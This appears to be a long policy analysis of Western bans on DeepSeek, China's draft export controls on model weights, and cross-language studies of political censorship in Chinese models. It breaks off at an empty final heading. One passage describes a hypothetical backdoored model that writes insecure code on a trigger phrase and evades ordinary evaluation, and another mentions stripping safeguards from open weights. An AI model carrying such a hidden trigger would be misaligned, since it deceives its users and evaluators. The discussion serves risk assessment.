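Many officials had lost access to DeepSeek long before the DHS order. On 31 January 2025, NASA's chief AI officer prohibited the use of DeepSeek with the agency's data or on government-issued devices and networks, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). At about the same time, the House of Representatives told its staff not to install DeepSeek on House phones, computers and tablets. The Navy and the Department of Commerce also prohibited it on government devices. After the DHS order, civilian agencies could no longer decide for themselves whether to ban DeepSeek.

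Several states, including New York, Tennessee and Virginia, restricted DeepSeek for government personnel. Virginia's Executive Order 46, of 11 February 2025, bans DeepSeek on devices the government owns or leases and on networks it owns or maintains, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Such a rule depends on who owns the equipment, regardless of the user's purpose. A public university is a state institution, so wording like this may well cover its laptops and campus network, but it would not cover a private university's. Whether a public university is covered depends on how the state defines its agencies and how the university applies the order. No national rule settles the question, and no national research exemption like the one in section 6604 applies to state bans. A researcher at a public university therefore needs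 to read the state's order and the university's own policy before downloading anything.

South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because of worries about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It is unclear whether the blocks are still in force. They kept ministry staff from reaching the Chinese service, but a Korean university could still use it or download the weights.

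### The case the House committees made

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee and China committee published a joint report arguing for much wider restrictions. During their seven-month investigation, they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which use Chinese open-weight models. The report also draws on classified briefings and has a classified annex, so outsiders can't check all of the evidence.

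Part of the committees' case concerns data and influence. American companies now use AI models to summarise customer records, route support requests and automate tasks deep inside their networks. The committees argue that a company that installs a model also brings in its developers' priorities and assumptions, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They add that a model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Anyone can also download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and that product's customers won't know where the model came from.

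The committees' other main worry is dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to the committees, Chinese AI developers can undercut their American rivals because state funds and subsidised computing power help cover their losses. Licence terms are already becoming less generous, with some new licences requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

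The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks, because a company can replace a model by changing software, while a carrier has to send someone up every tower to replace its radios. The committees estimate that replacing models can take months of work, but that is still much less disruptive than replacing radios. A developer also can't take back weights that a company has already downloaded under a permissive licence such as DeepSeek's, so the company would lose only future versions. The committees are more convincing when they say that models are harder to find than radios, since a company can't replace a Chinese model it doesn't know it has.

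The committees also point to hacking. An American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say that because the weights are public, anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They cite the breaches of several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is a serious argument about publishing weights, but a ban on government use doesn't stop attackers outside the government from using the models. If anything, the threat is a reason for defenders to study them.

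Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the report's twelve recommendations. The committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains. This could help contractors comply with the DHS order, which currently requires them to find DeepSeek in products whose makers may never have mentioned it. Other recommendations call for an American open-weight initiative and for systematic evaluation of Chinese models. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and concluded that no American open-weight model yet performs as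 well as customers want at a price they will pay.

None of these recommendations is law. If Congress adopted the one on contract work, the ban would extend from DeepSeek to all Chinese developers. A research team under a federal contract could then be barred from using Kimi and Qwen as well, unless the law included an exception like the one in section 6604.

### DHS's reasons, tested on each route

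Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors". Most of the dangers he described come from sending information to DeepSeek, and people who run the weights themselves don't send it any. The table shows how each reason applies to the company's app, its API, and weights that an organisation runs on its own server.

| DHS's reason | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's API | Weights on one's own server |
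|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores data in China, where the state can demand access | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| DeepSeek collects account details and may track users | Applies | Applies to the account, less to the device | Doesn't apply |
| Prompts may carry sensitive information to China | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply, unless the model has internet access |
| The models may contain malware or security flaws | Evidence of flaws in the iPhone app | That evidence doesn't apply | That evidence doesn't apply, but other flaws are possible |
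| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Applies | Applies | Applies |

The first three reasons make a good case against using the app for official work. An employee who asks the chatbot to summarise a draft contract sends the contract to a company in China. DHS warned that such material, alone or combined with public data, could produce useful intelligence about Americans or government programmes. The API carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because a program can send thousands of documents without anyone looking at them. CyberScoop notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too, but an American provider doesn't keep its data under Chinese law.

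These reasons are weaker for research. A political scientist who asks DeepSeek's app about Tiananmen sends the question and some account details to China. The risk is small if the researcher uses a separate account and a computer that holds nothing else. The danger comes from what people type, and researchers can choose test questions that contain no secrets.

Downloaded weights avoid the problem if the user runs them locally, on a computer that can even be offline. If a researcher rents access from a hosting company, that company receives the prompts, but DeepSeek doesn't have to. Any model working as an agent, with permission to browse the web or send messages, could also pass information on. An agency can check for this by monitoring the traffic leaving its network, which DHS already encourages agencies to do until they have finished removing DeepSeek.

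The malware argument is the weakest as DHS presented it. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the only research DHS cited for it was a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar attributes that study to the mobile security company NowSecure. Serious flaws in a phone app are a good reason to delete the app, but they aren't evidence that the model's weights are unsafe. Downloading models carries some risk, because certain older file formats can run hidden code when opened, and some models come with additional scripts. Newer formats that store only numbers avoid the first problem, and a security team can read the scripts.

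A flaw in what the model has learned would be harder to find. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Antivirus software would miss this because there would be no malicious program to detect, and testers who never used the phrase would see normal behaviour. The committees make this point about ordinary evaluations, and it applies fully to downloaded weights. It is a reasonable argument for keeping an untested model away from important systems. But finding out whether DeepSeek's models have such a flaw requires testing them, and the most thorough tests require the weights.

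The last reason, inaccurate or biased content, applies to every access route and, to some extent, to every developer's models. Officials who rely on the answers should worry about it, but many researchers want to study the bias.

DHS could defend its broad wording by arguing that an order to remove everything is easier to enforce. A rule that permitted DeepSeek on isolated servers would require someone to verify that each server was isolated, at agencies with very different levels of skill. A rule can also target what companies do with data. Since 19 October 2026, contract terms from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, have barred contractors from selling government data to third parties or using it to train language models. These terms protect data from misuse by companies of any nationality, but they wouldn't stop a Chinese authority from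 demanding data held in China.

### Who can still do research

Most researchers can still study DeepSeek's models. The DHS order doesn't apply to private individuals or businesses in the United States, as The Korea Times notes, and it doesn't bind researchers abroad. A private university or an independent safety group can question DeepSeek's app, run thousands of prompts through the API, or examine the weights, as long as the work isn't part of a federal contract. Federal grants fund much American university research. The contractor clause doesn't ordinarily apply to grants, but an agency can attach its own conditions to them.

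The order mainly affects people who work for the government, either directly or under contract. At civilian agencies, it applies to a downloaded copy in a testing laboratory much as it does to a chatbot on an official's phone, unless DHS granted an exception. Staff at state universities may also face restrictions, depending on their state. Some institutions may ban more than they have to, since a university with a few federal contracts may find it simpler to ban DeepSeek across campus than to separate its federal projects from the rest.

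These restrictions could leave the government with too little expertise of its own. The committees want it to evaluate Chinese models systematically, but to evaluate DeepSeek's, it must either exempt civilian scientists from the restrictions or rely on the intelligence agencies and outside researchers.

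## China's proposed export controls on model weights

Most researchers can still download Chinese weights despite Western bans, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. Publishing the most advanced models may soon require a licence from Beijing. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of leading language models. The controls are still a draft, but the announcement also created a duty to register exports, effective the same day.

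### The talks before the announcement

The Ministry of Commerce had been discussing restrictions with developers since about June. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Two said the talks covered open and closed models. One said officials had also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

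The proposal followed a similar move by the United States, which ordered in June that foreigners should have no access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Chinese authorities also feared that Washington might use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software. They were worried about losing companies as well as models. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore.

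The strictest proposal came from a group of Chinese legal experts who met in May and whose discussion appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. They suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use for the most sensitive frontier models. In July, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) pointed out that the proposal was unofficial and that the government had not decided anything. The October draft was much less strict about open releases.

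### What is in force and what is only proposed

China has a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce has revised it regularly since 2001. In 2020 the ministry added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. The catalogue is separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

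Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary. Of the 23 AI technologies, six would go on the prohibited list and 17 on the restricted list, for which exporters would need a licence. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, and no final catalogue appears to have been published by then.

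Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone who wants to export one of the 40 technologies must first register on the Ministry of Commerce's website, even if the export had begun before 16 October and was not yet complete. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They have to register if they transfer ownership of the technology abroad, license technology located in China for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases by notice.

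*技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that registration exists to inform the authorities about exports and guard against possible risks. Registration is not a licence and, according to the firm, doesn't put a technology on the restricted list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary registration system, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before it decides what to license.

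A company may have to register when it puts weights on Hugging Face, even though it doesn't sell anything or sign a contract. An open licence such as DeepSeek's permits people abroad to use the technology, and the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have read the rule this way. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that both had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). ChinaTechNews calls this an approval, although the announcement only requires companies to register.

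### Three tests for a model's core technology

The most important entry for foreign researchers covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes weights, source code, architecture designs, methods that make training or running a model more efficient, and key checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model meets at least one of three tests:

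1. Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

Some press coverage describes the rule more narrowly. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the restriction applies to models that are trained on "important data" and also pass the size or ranking test. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat the data rule as a separate entry. Under that reading, a two-trillion-parameter model would need a licence whatever its training data.

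No Chinese model met the first test when the draft came out. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the largest training runs by Chinese developers took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. That threshold comes from American regulation. It appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a US export rule of January 2025 that the Trump administration withdrew that May, and California's AI safety law SB 53.

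The size test has more effect. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters as of October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai had models near or above one trillion, and their next ones could easily exceed the threshold. Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. It refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but names none of them. There are many leaderboards, and their rankings often differ. A model can qualify by its overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. Taken literally, the test could require a licence for a small model because it was one of the ten safest in the world. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is well below two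 trillion parameters, but it was the most used model on the intermediary OpenRouter, according to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. If the ministries accept OpenRouter's ranking, the model qualifies on that basis alone.

A model can also drop out of the controls, because its ranking is assessed at the time of export. If a model is controlled only because of its ranking, its developer could wait until ten newer models have overtaken it, which may take only a few months, and then release the weights without a licence. Foreign researchers would still get the model after this delay.

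### A worked example

The first two tests can give opposite results for the same model, because they measure different things. The usual estimate of training operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

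Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the threshold. But if the model has more than two trillion parameters in total, the developer needs a licence anyway.

A model with a design called mixture of experts has fewer active parameters than total parameters. Much of the model consists of smaller networks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them to process each token. Different tokens may go to different experts, so all the experts learn something over a training run. The active parameters are those used for a single token, and they determine the amount of computation. The total includes every expert, and the file that users download must contain all of them.

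According to TecAdmin, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion (about 3%) are active for any one token. By the same formula, Alibaba would have had to train it on roughly 235 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active, seven trillion tokens would be enough.

The table applies the tests to three hypothetical models, each trained on 50 trillion tokens.

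| Active parameters | Total parameters | Estimated operations | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.4 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | Yes, because of its size |
| 100 billion | 1.9 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | Only if it ranks in a top ten |
| 400 billion | 1.9 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, because of its training operations |

Chinese developers have good reason to build models like the first one, because they have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals and a mixture of experts gives them a large model for relatively little computation. A rule based only on training operations would therefore miss most of China's best models. The size test covers them, but developers can easily avoid it because they choose the number of experts. ChinaTalk expects that some companies might design models just under two trillion parameters. The second row shows that this would work unless the model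 was good or popular enough to reach a top ten.

### Models trained on sensitive data

Separate entries apply to models that companies offer as a service after training them on data the state considers sensitive. Companies would need a licence to export a model trained on "important data", which in Chinese law means information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. They could not export a model trained on "core data" at all, a higher grade for information whose leak could do particularly serious harm.

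These entries would apply even if the data never leaves China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model in China on important data and then sends only the weights to a customer abroad. Chinese data law already regulates the transfer of the data itself, and the draft would add a control on exporting weights trained on that data.

There are two exceptions for important data. One applies if the data was legally available to the public. The other applies if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets three conditions: the data did not substantially improve its core research abilities in the field concerned, it took the necessary security measures, and the model's answers don't reproduce the data. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 50 billion tokens. A model that qualifies for an exception may still need a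 licence under one of the three tests for core technology.

Outsiders could rarely check how a company applied these rules, because developers say little about their training data. If a company withheld a model because of important data, foreigners would probably see only that the model wasn't available to download.

### What stays open and what would need a licence

The ministry explained how the rules would apply to different ways of selling AI abroad in a set of questions and answers, reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Someone who sends a question to a server in China and gets an answer back uses the model without receiving it. The table shows the result for a model on the restricted list.

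| How the model reaches people abroad | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | No licence |
| Lightweight version on a user's own device | No licence |
| Technology that is already public | No licence |
| New open-source release | Licence, with automatic approval promised |
| Joint research using foreign resources | Licence, with automatic approval promised |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval promised |
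| Weights delivered to a customer abroad | Ordinary licence |

The exemption for public technology protects researchers' access to weights that are already public. Kimi K3's weights have been public since July, so nobody needs a Chinese licence to copy them from one foreign server to another. The exemption doesn't cover a model's first release, which is when the technology leaves China. ChinaTalk notes that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

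The ministry hasn't defined "lightweight" deployment in any detail, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to rely on the label. A compressed model on a phone clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a nearly complete model on a powerful workstation would. The API exemption depends on where the server is. If a Chinese company serves foreign customers from its own data centre in Singapore, the customers don't need a licence to use the model, but the company needs one to move the weights there.

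The ministry's assurance about APIs covers only restricted models. A model trained on core data would be on the prohibited list, so foreigners might not be able to use it even through a website.

The rules could affect joint projects well before they affect the public. If a Chinese laboratory gave a foreign university checkpoints for a study of how a model's abilities develop during training, the laboratory might already have to register, because it would be licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. Under the final rules it would also need a licence, although the ministry lists joint research that uses foreign resources among the cases for automatic approval.

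### How automatic the licences would be

The effect of the proposed controls depends largely on what "automatic licence" means. The ministry says that in most cases a company could export as soon as it had reported the export. But according to Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, China has no procedure for issuing automatic licences for technology. It has used them for imported goods since 2004, and they usually take ten working days. A similar delay in releasing model weights would hardly matter to a researcher.

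Colville thinks that the authorities mainly want to monitor open releases, which are part of the leadership's AI strategy, but he also points out that the system would let them delay or block a release whenever they wanted. After the government introduced export controls on rare earths in April 2025, for example, the Ministry of Commerce processed ordinary licences so slowly that it badly disrupted supplies to the rest of the world without announcing a ban. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, similarly concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models but has made clear that it could.

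The draft rules may also cover software other than models. They restrict technology for running AI models more efficiently if it belongs to a model that meets one of the three tests. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system of this kind that supports V4.1-Flash, the most used model on OpenRouter. Colville argues that DeepInfer could therefore have needed a licence if the rules had been in force, but that nobody can be sure.

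### What the developers released in autumn 2026

Several major releases in the weeks after the announcement show how companies behaved under the registration duty.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Limits on hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Published in November | Reduced |
| Hy4 | Tencent | Published on 20 November | Reduced by filtering the training data |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Withheld | Reduced by removing training data on attacks |

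Tencent became more open after the draft export controls. In April, it was still selling its flagship models only as a hosted service. When it launched Hy4 on 4 November, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards within days. It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that Tencent had filtered material on developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), reverse engineering and penetration testing out of the training data, but kept content useful for defence.

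Alibaba became less open with Qwen4-Max. It withheld the weights and promised only smaller open models from the same series, despite taking steps to make the model safer. Stan reports that Alibaba kept training data on finding and repairing software flaws but removed data that would make the model better at attacks. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

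Ding and Anderson, two Bloomberg journalists, link the reduced hacking abilities to the government's proposal, and the draft gives companies a reason to reduce them. It would prohibit the export of AI that generates malicious code and evades detection above certain thresholds, if it could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also restrict the export of AI that finds software vulnerabilities above certain benchmarks. The promised automatic licences cover only restricted technology, so a company could not publish the weights of a model that reached the prohibited level.

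But the dates suggest that the draft was not the original cause. Tencent launched Hy4 only 19 days after the announcement and must have chosen the training data for such a large model well before that. The companies may have known what was coming, since the ministry says it consulted the main ones beforehand. They also had other reasons to act. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai had already taken precautions with GLM-5.3, according to Ding and Anderson. Before publishing the weights in August, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems.

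The draft doesn't explain Alibaba's decision very well either. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and would need a licence, but open releases are supposed to get one automatically, and for now a company only has to register. In the same month, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which almost certainly falls under the draft too, since it scored 67.2 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, well ahead of the 59.6 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Alibaba could probably have published its model as well.

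Money is a more convincing explanation for why Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, as it was for the company's closed models in the spring, before the reported talks began. Alibaba sells access to Qwen4-Max through its own cloud, and if the weights were public, other hosts could sell the same model for less. It can attract developers with smaller open models and charge for the best one. Alibaba may also have been worried about safety or the ministry's reaction, but nobody outside the company can tell how much these concerns mattered.

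### Beijing's reasons

The Ministry of Commerce gives safety as its main reason for the revision. It argues that criminals or other non-state groups could attack essential systems using AI that writes malicious code, and that AI must remain under human control. It calls the revision routine, in line with international practice, and not directed at any country.

The safety argument fits the entries on hacking well but is less convincing for the entry on weights. Under the draft, a company would need an ordinary licence to deliver weights to one bank in Singapore, but would get an automatic licence to publish the same weights for everyone, including criminals. A government mainly worried about misuse would be more likely to do the opposite. Training a model efficiently could also put it in a top ten, but would not make it dangerous.

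Another reading is that China wants to protect a valuable industry. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who say that the list should prevent core technologies from leaving the country. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in Hong Kong's HK01, describes the technologies as strategic assets that give China bargaining power, as American chip controls do for Washington. This reading explains why the list includes chip design and solar panels, and why the government would control the sale of a company like Manus. ChinaTalk also considers the rules on frontier models to be mainly about intellectual property, but notes that Xi Jinping regards protecting intellectual property as part of national security.

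But protecting the industry doesn't explain why the draft still allows open releases, since a company that publishes its weights gives away much of its technology. The government seems to have accepted this because open models win users and influence abroad for Chinese AI. The draft therefore looks like a compromise in which companies can keep publishing, but the government learns in advance what they plan to publish and can block a release.

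### Whether large open releases will end

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that Beijing is about to end large open releases. Moonshot and Tencent published the weights of flagship models after the announcement, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week. The ministry has also publicly promised automatic licences for open-source releases, a promise that would be awkward to withdraw immediately.

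The longer term is less certain. The promises are part of a draft, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to treat them as exemptions until the final catalogue and its procedures appear. The registered releases also took place when companies didn't need a licence, so they can't show how the ministry would handle an application for a ten-trillion-parameter model. If relations with Washington get worse, or someone uses an open Chinese model in a serious attack on China, officials will already have a procedure for stopping the next release.

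Companies may also become more cautious without being ordered to. A developer already unsure whether to publish its best model now also has to consider the paperwork and the ministry's possible reaction. From abroad, it would be very hard to tell a refused licence from a commercial decision not to publish, because in both cases the model would be available only through an API, and neither the company nor the ministry would have much reason to explain why.

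### What researchers would lose

If Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models but kept their APIs open, researchers abroad could still measure what the models can do and how they answer political questions. They could no longer look inside a new model for facts it has learned but doesn't state, retrain it, or run it without the developer's filter. Nobody outside the company could determine how much of any reluctance by Kimi K3's successors to criticise China comes from hidden filtering.

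Researchers' results would also be harder to verify after a provider withdrew a model. The provider can see every prompt they send and can close their accounts, which matters if the research is likely to embarrass the company.

Models with reduced abilities cause a different problem, because researchers can have the complete weights and still not know what the developer is capable of. A test of Hy4's hacking skills measures what remained after Tencent filtered the training data, and provides little evidence of what Tencent could build with the full data. Foreign governments that use public models to estimate how far China is behind the United States may therefore underestimate China's abilities. The reductions also may not be permanent, because anyone with the weights can try to teach the model the missing skills. Li Xiaojian, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering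 out such training data is a good balance of cost and effect but can't eliminate the risk.

Researchers would lose access gradually, since models already public would remain available. They could keep studying Kimi K3 for years, but as newer closed models replaced it, their findings would apply less and less to the systems people were using.

The Chinese draft would be particularly awkward for American institutions. It would require licences to export new weights but leave apps and APIs unrestricted, while the Department of Homeland Security objects most strongly to DeepSeek's app and API. If Beijing refused those licences, an American laboratory that is not allowed to send its data to China would have no acceptable way to test the newest Chinese models.

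## The same political questions in Chinese and English

Foreigners who can reach a Chinese model, even if only through an API, can ask it the same political question in Chinese and English and compare the answers. An evasive answer may be due to who built the model or to the language of the question, because a model learns about China from different texts in each language. Testing only Chinese models, and only in Chinese, can't separate these two causes. Several teams have tried to separate them, and they disagree about which matters more.

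### The 145-question study

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compares four Chinese models with five American ones. Pan and Xu, both political scientists, wrote 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Nearly all the questions begin "Please tell me about" and then name a person, event, law or organisation, such as the Tank Man of Tiananmen Square or the religious group Falun Gong.

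They put each question to each model in 100 separate conversations, though they got fewer from Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese. DeepSeek and GPT-4o were 2025 models, and the rest dated from 2023. The results for Chinese prompts are below, rounded and averaged over the settings tested.

| Model | Refusals | Average length in characters, without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
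|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | about 405 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | about 245 | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 447 | 9% |
| Llama 2, "uncensored" version | 3% | 328 | Not measured |
| GPT-4 | 2% | about 385 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 1% | 318 | Not measured |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | about 515 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | about 980 | 8% |

Pan and Xu counted a reply as a refusal if it was no longer than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I am unable". This rule matched human judgment more than 90% of the time. They called an answer completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she was a journalist and was arrested. These accuracy scores matched human judgment 83% of the time.

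The difference in refusals is very large, but the differences in answer length and accuracy are less clear. GPT-4o writes far longer answers than any other model. Without it, the American models average about 390 characters and the Chinese models about 360. BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave slightly fewer completely inaccurate answers than GPT-4, although BaiChuan refused so often that it had fewer chances to be wrong.

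Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, some left out the main point, and others were false. One Chinese model described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall. One model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such an answer may come from a filter or from a model that knows little and makes something up.

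### What the less sensitive questions rule out

Chinese models might refuse more often because their developers had less money and computing power, or because Chinese customers wanted something different. To test these explanations, Pan and Xu used their own judgment to pick out 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive, then checked that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information about them. These questions cover subjects that people in China can discuss or on which the government publicises its own account, such as Xi Jinping, the Charity Law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

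A model that is weak or overcautious in general should refuse these questions about as often as it refuses the others. The Chinese models refused them much less often, and the gap between Chinese and American models shrank. Answer lengths in Pan and Xu's supplement show the same pattern. DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on the 30 questions and 405 on the full set, while GPT-4's averaged about 415 and 385. DeepSeek could evidently write at length about Chinese politics, but it wrote less when the subject was sensitive. Technical and market differences therefore can't explain the whole gap.

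The control does not rule out the possibility that the models lacked information about the more sensitive subjects, which are also less famous. Any model's training data includes a great deal about Mao Zedong, but perhaps almost nothing about a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. The phrases that counted as refusals included "I do not know", so a model that lacked the information could be counted as refusing. Chinese censors have also removed much of what people wrote about protests, which leaves gaps in the text available for training.

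Pan and Xu tested this explanation by comparing languages. If gaps in Chinese text were the main cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the increase for each was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. In Chinese, the refusal rates of DeepSeek and GPT-4o, the two models from 2025, differed by 36 percentage points. Pan and Xu give the English rates only in a graph, without numbers, so the effect of language is harder to state exactly.

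However, their measure could hardly have shown a large language effect in the American models. None of these models refused more than 2.8% of the Chinese prompts, so switching to English could lower the rate by at most 2.8 points. The measure also would not detect an American model's answers becoming friendlier to Beijing in Chinese without becoming refusals.

### Kimi in four languages

The US testing centre CAISI found a much larger language effect when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English. The scores in Spanish and Arabic were minimal. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

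CAISI describes these scores as censorship rates. For each question, it had a list of claims that the Party makes, and the score is the average share of those claims that the answer agreed with. Because the score doesn't measure refusals, a model could write long, fluent answers and still score high, or decline every question and perhaps score low. The 26% therefore can't be compared with DeepSeek's 36% in the 145-question study.

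### Ten questions about Taiwan

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports the opposite result for some Chinese models. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's parliament. In February 2026 he asked 17 models ten questions in English and the same ten in traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese but only one in English. Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English, and Qwen 2.5 passed three in Chinese and two in English. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have trained its model to spread propaganda to English speakers.

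Ten questions are far too few to support this. The scores for Kimi and Qwen differ by a single question, and MiniMax M2 passed one more question in English than in Chinese. Only DeepSeek Chat's result was statistically significant in Ko's test (p = 0.046). It rests on four questions that the model passed in Chinese and failed in English, with none the other way round. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight, so an exact test gives p = 0.125. Ko also counts 15 of the 17 models as biased by language, but his table shows five that passed and failed the same questions in both languages.

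The script may matter too. A question in traditional characters could lead a model towards what it learned from Taiwanese and Hong Kong sources, and Ko expects that simplified characters would bring out more of Beijing's positions. Checking this would require testing both scripts. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used both in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, putting 1,200 questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English.

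### Separating origin from language

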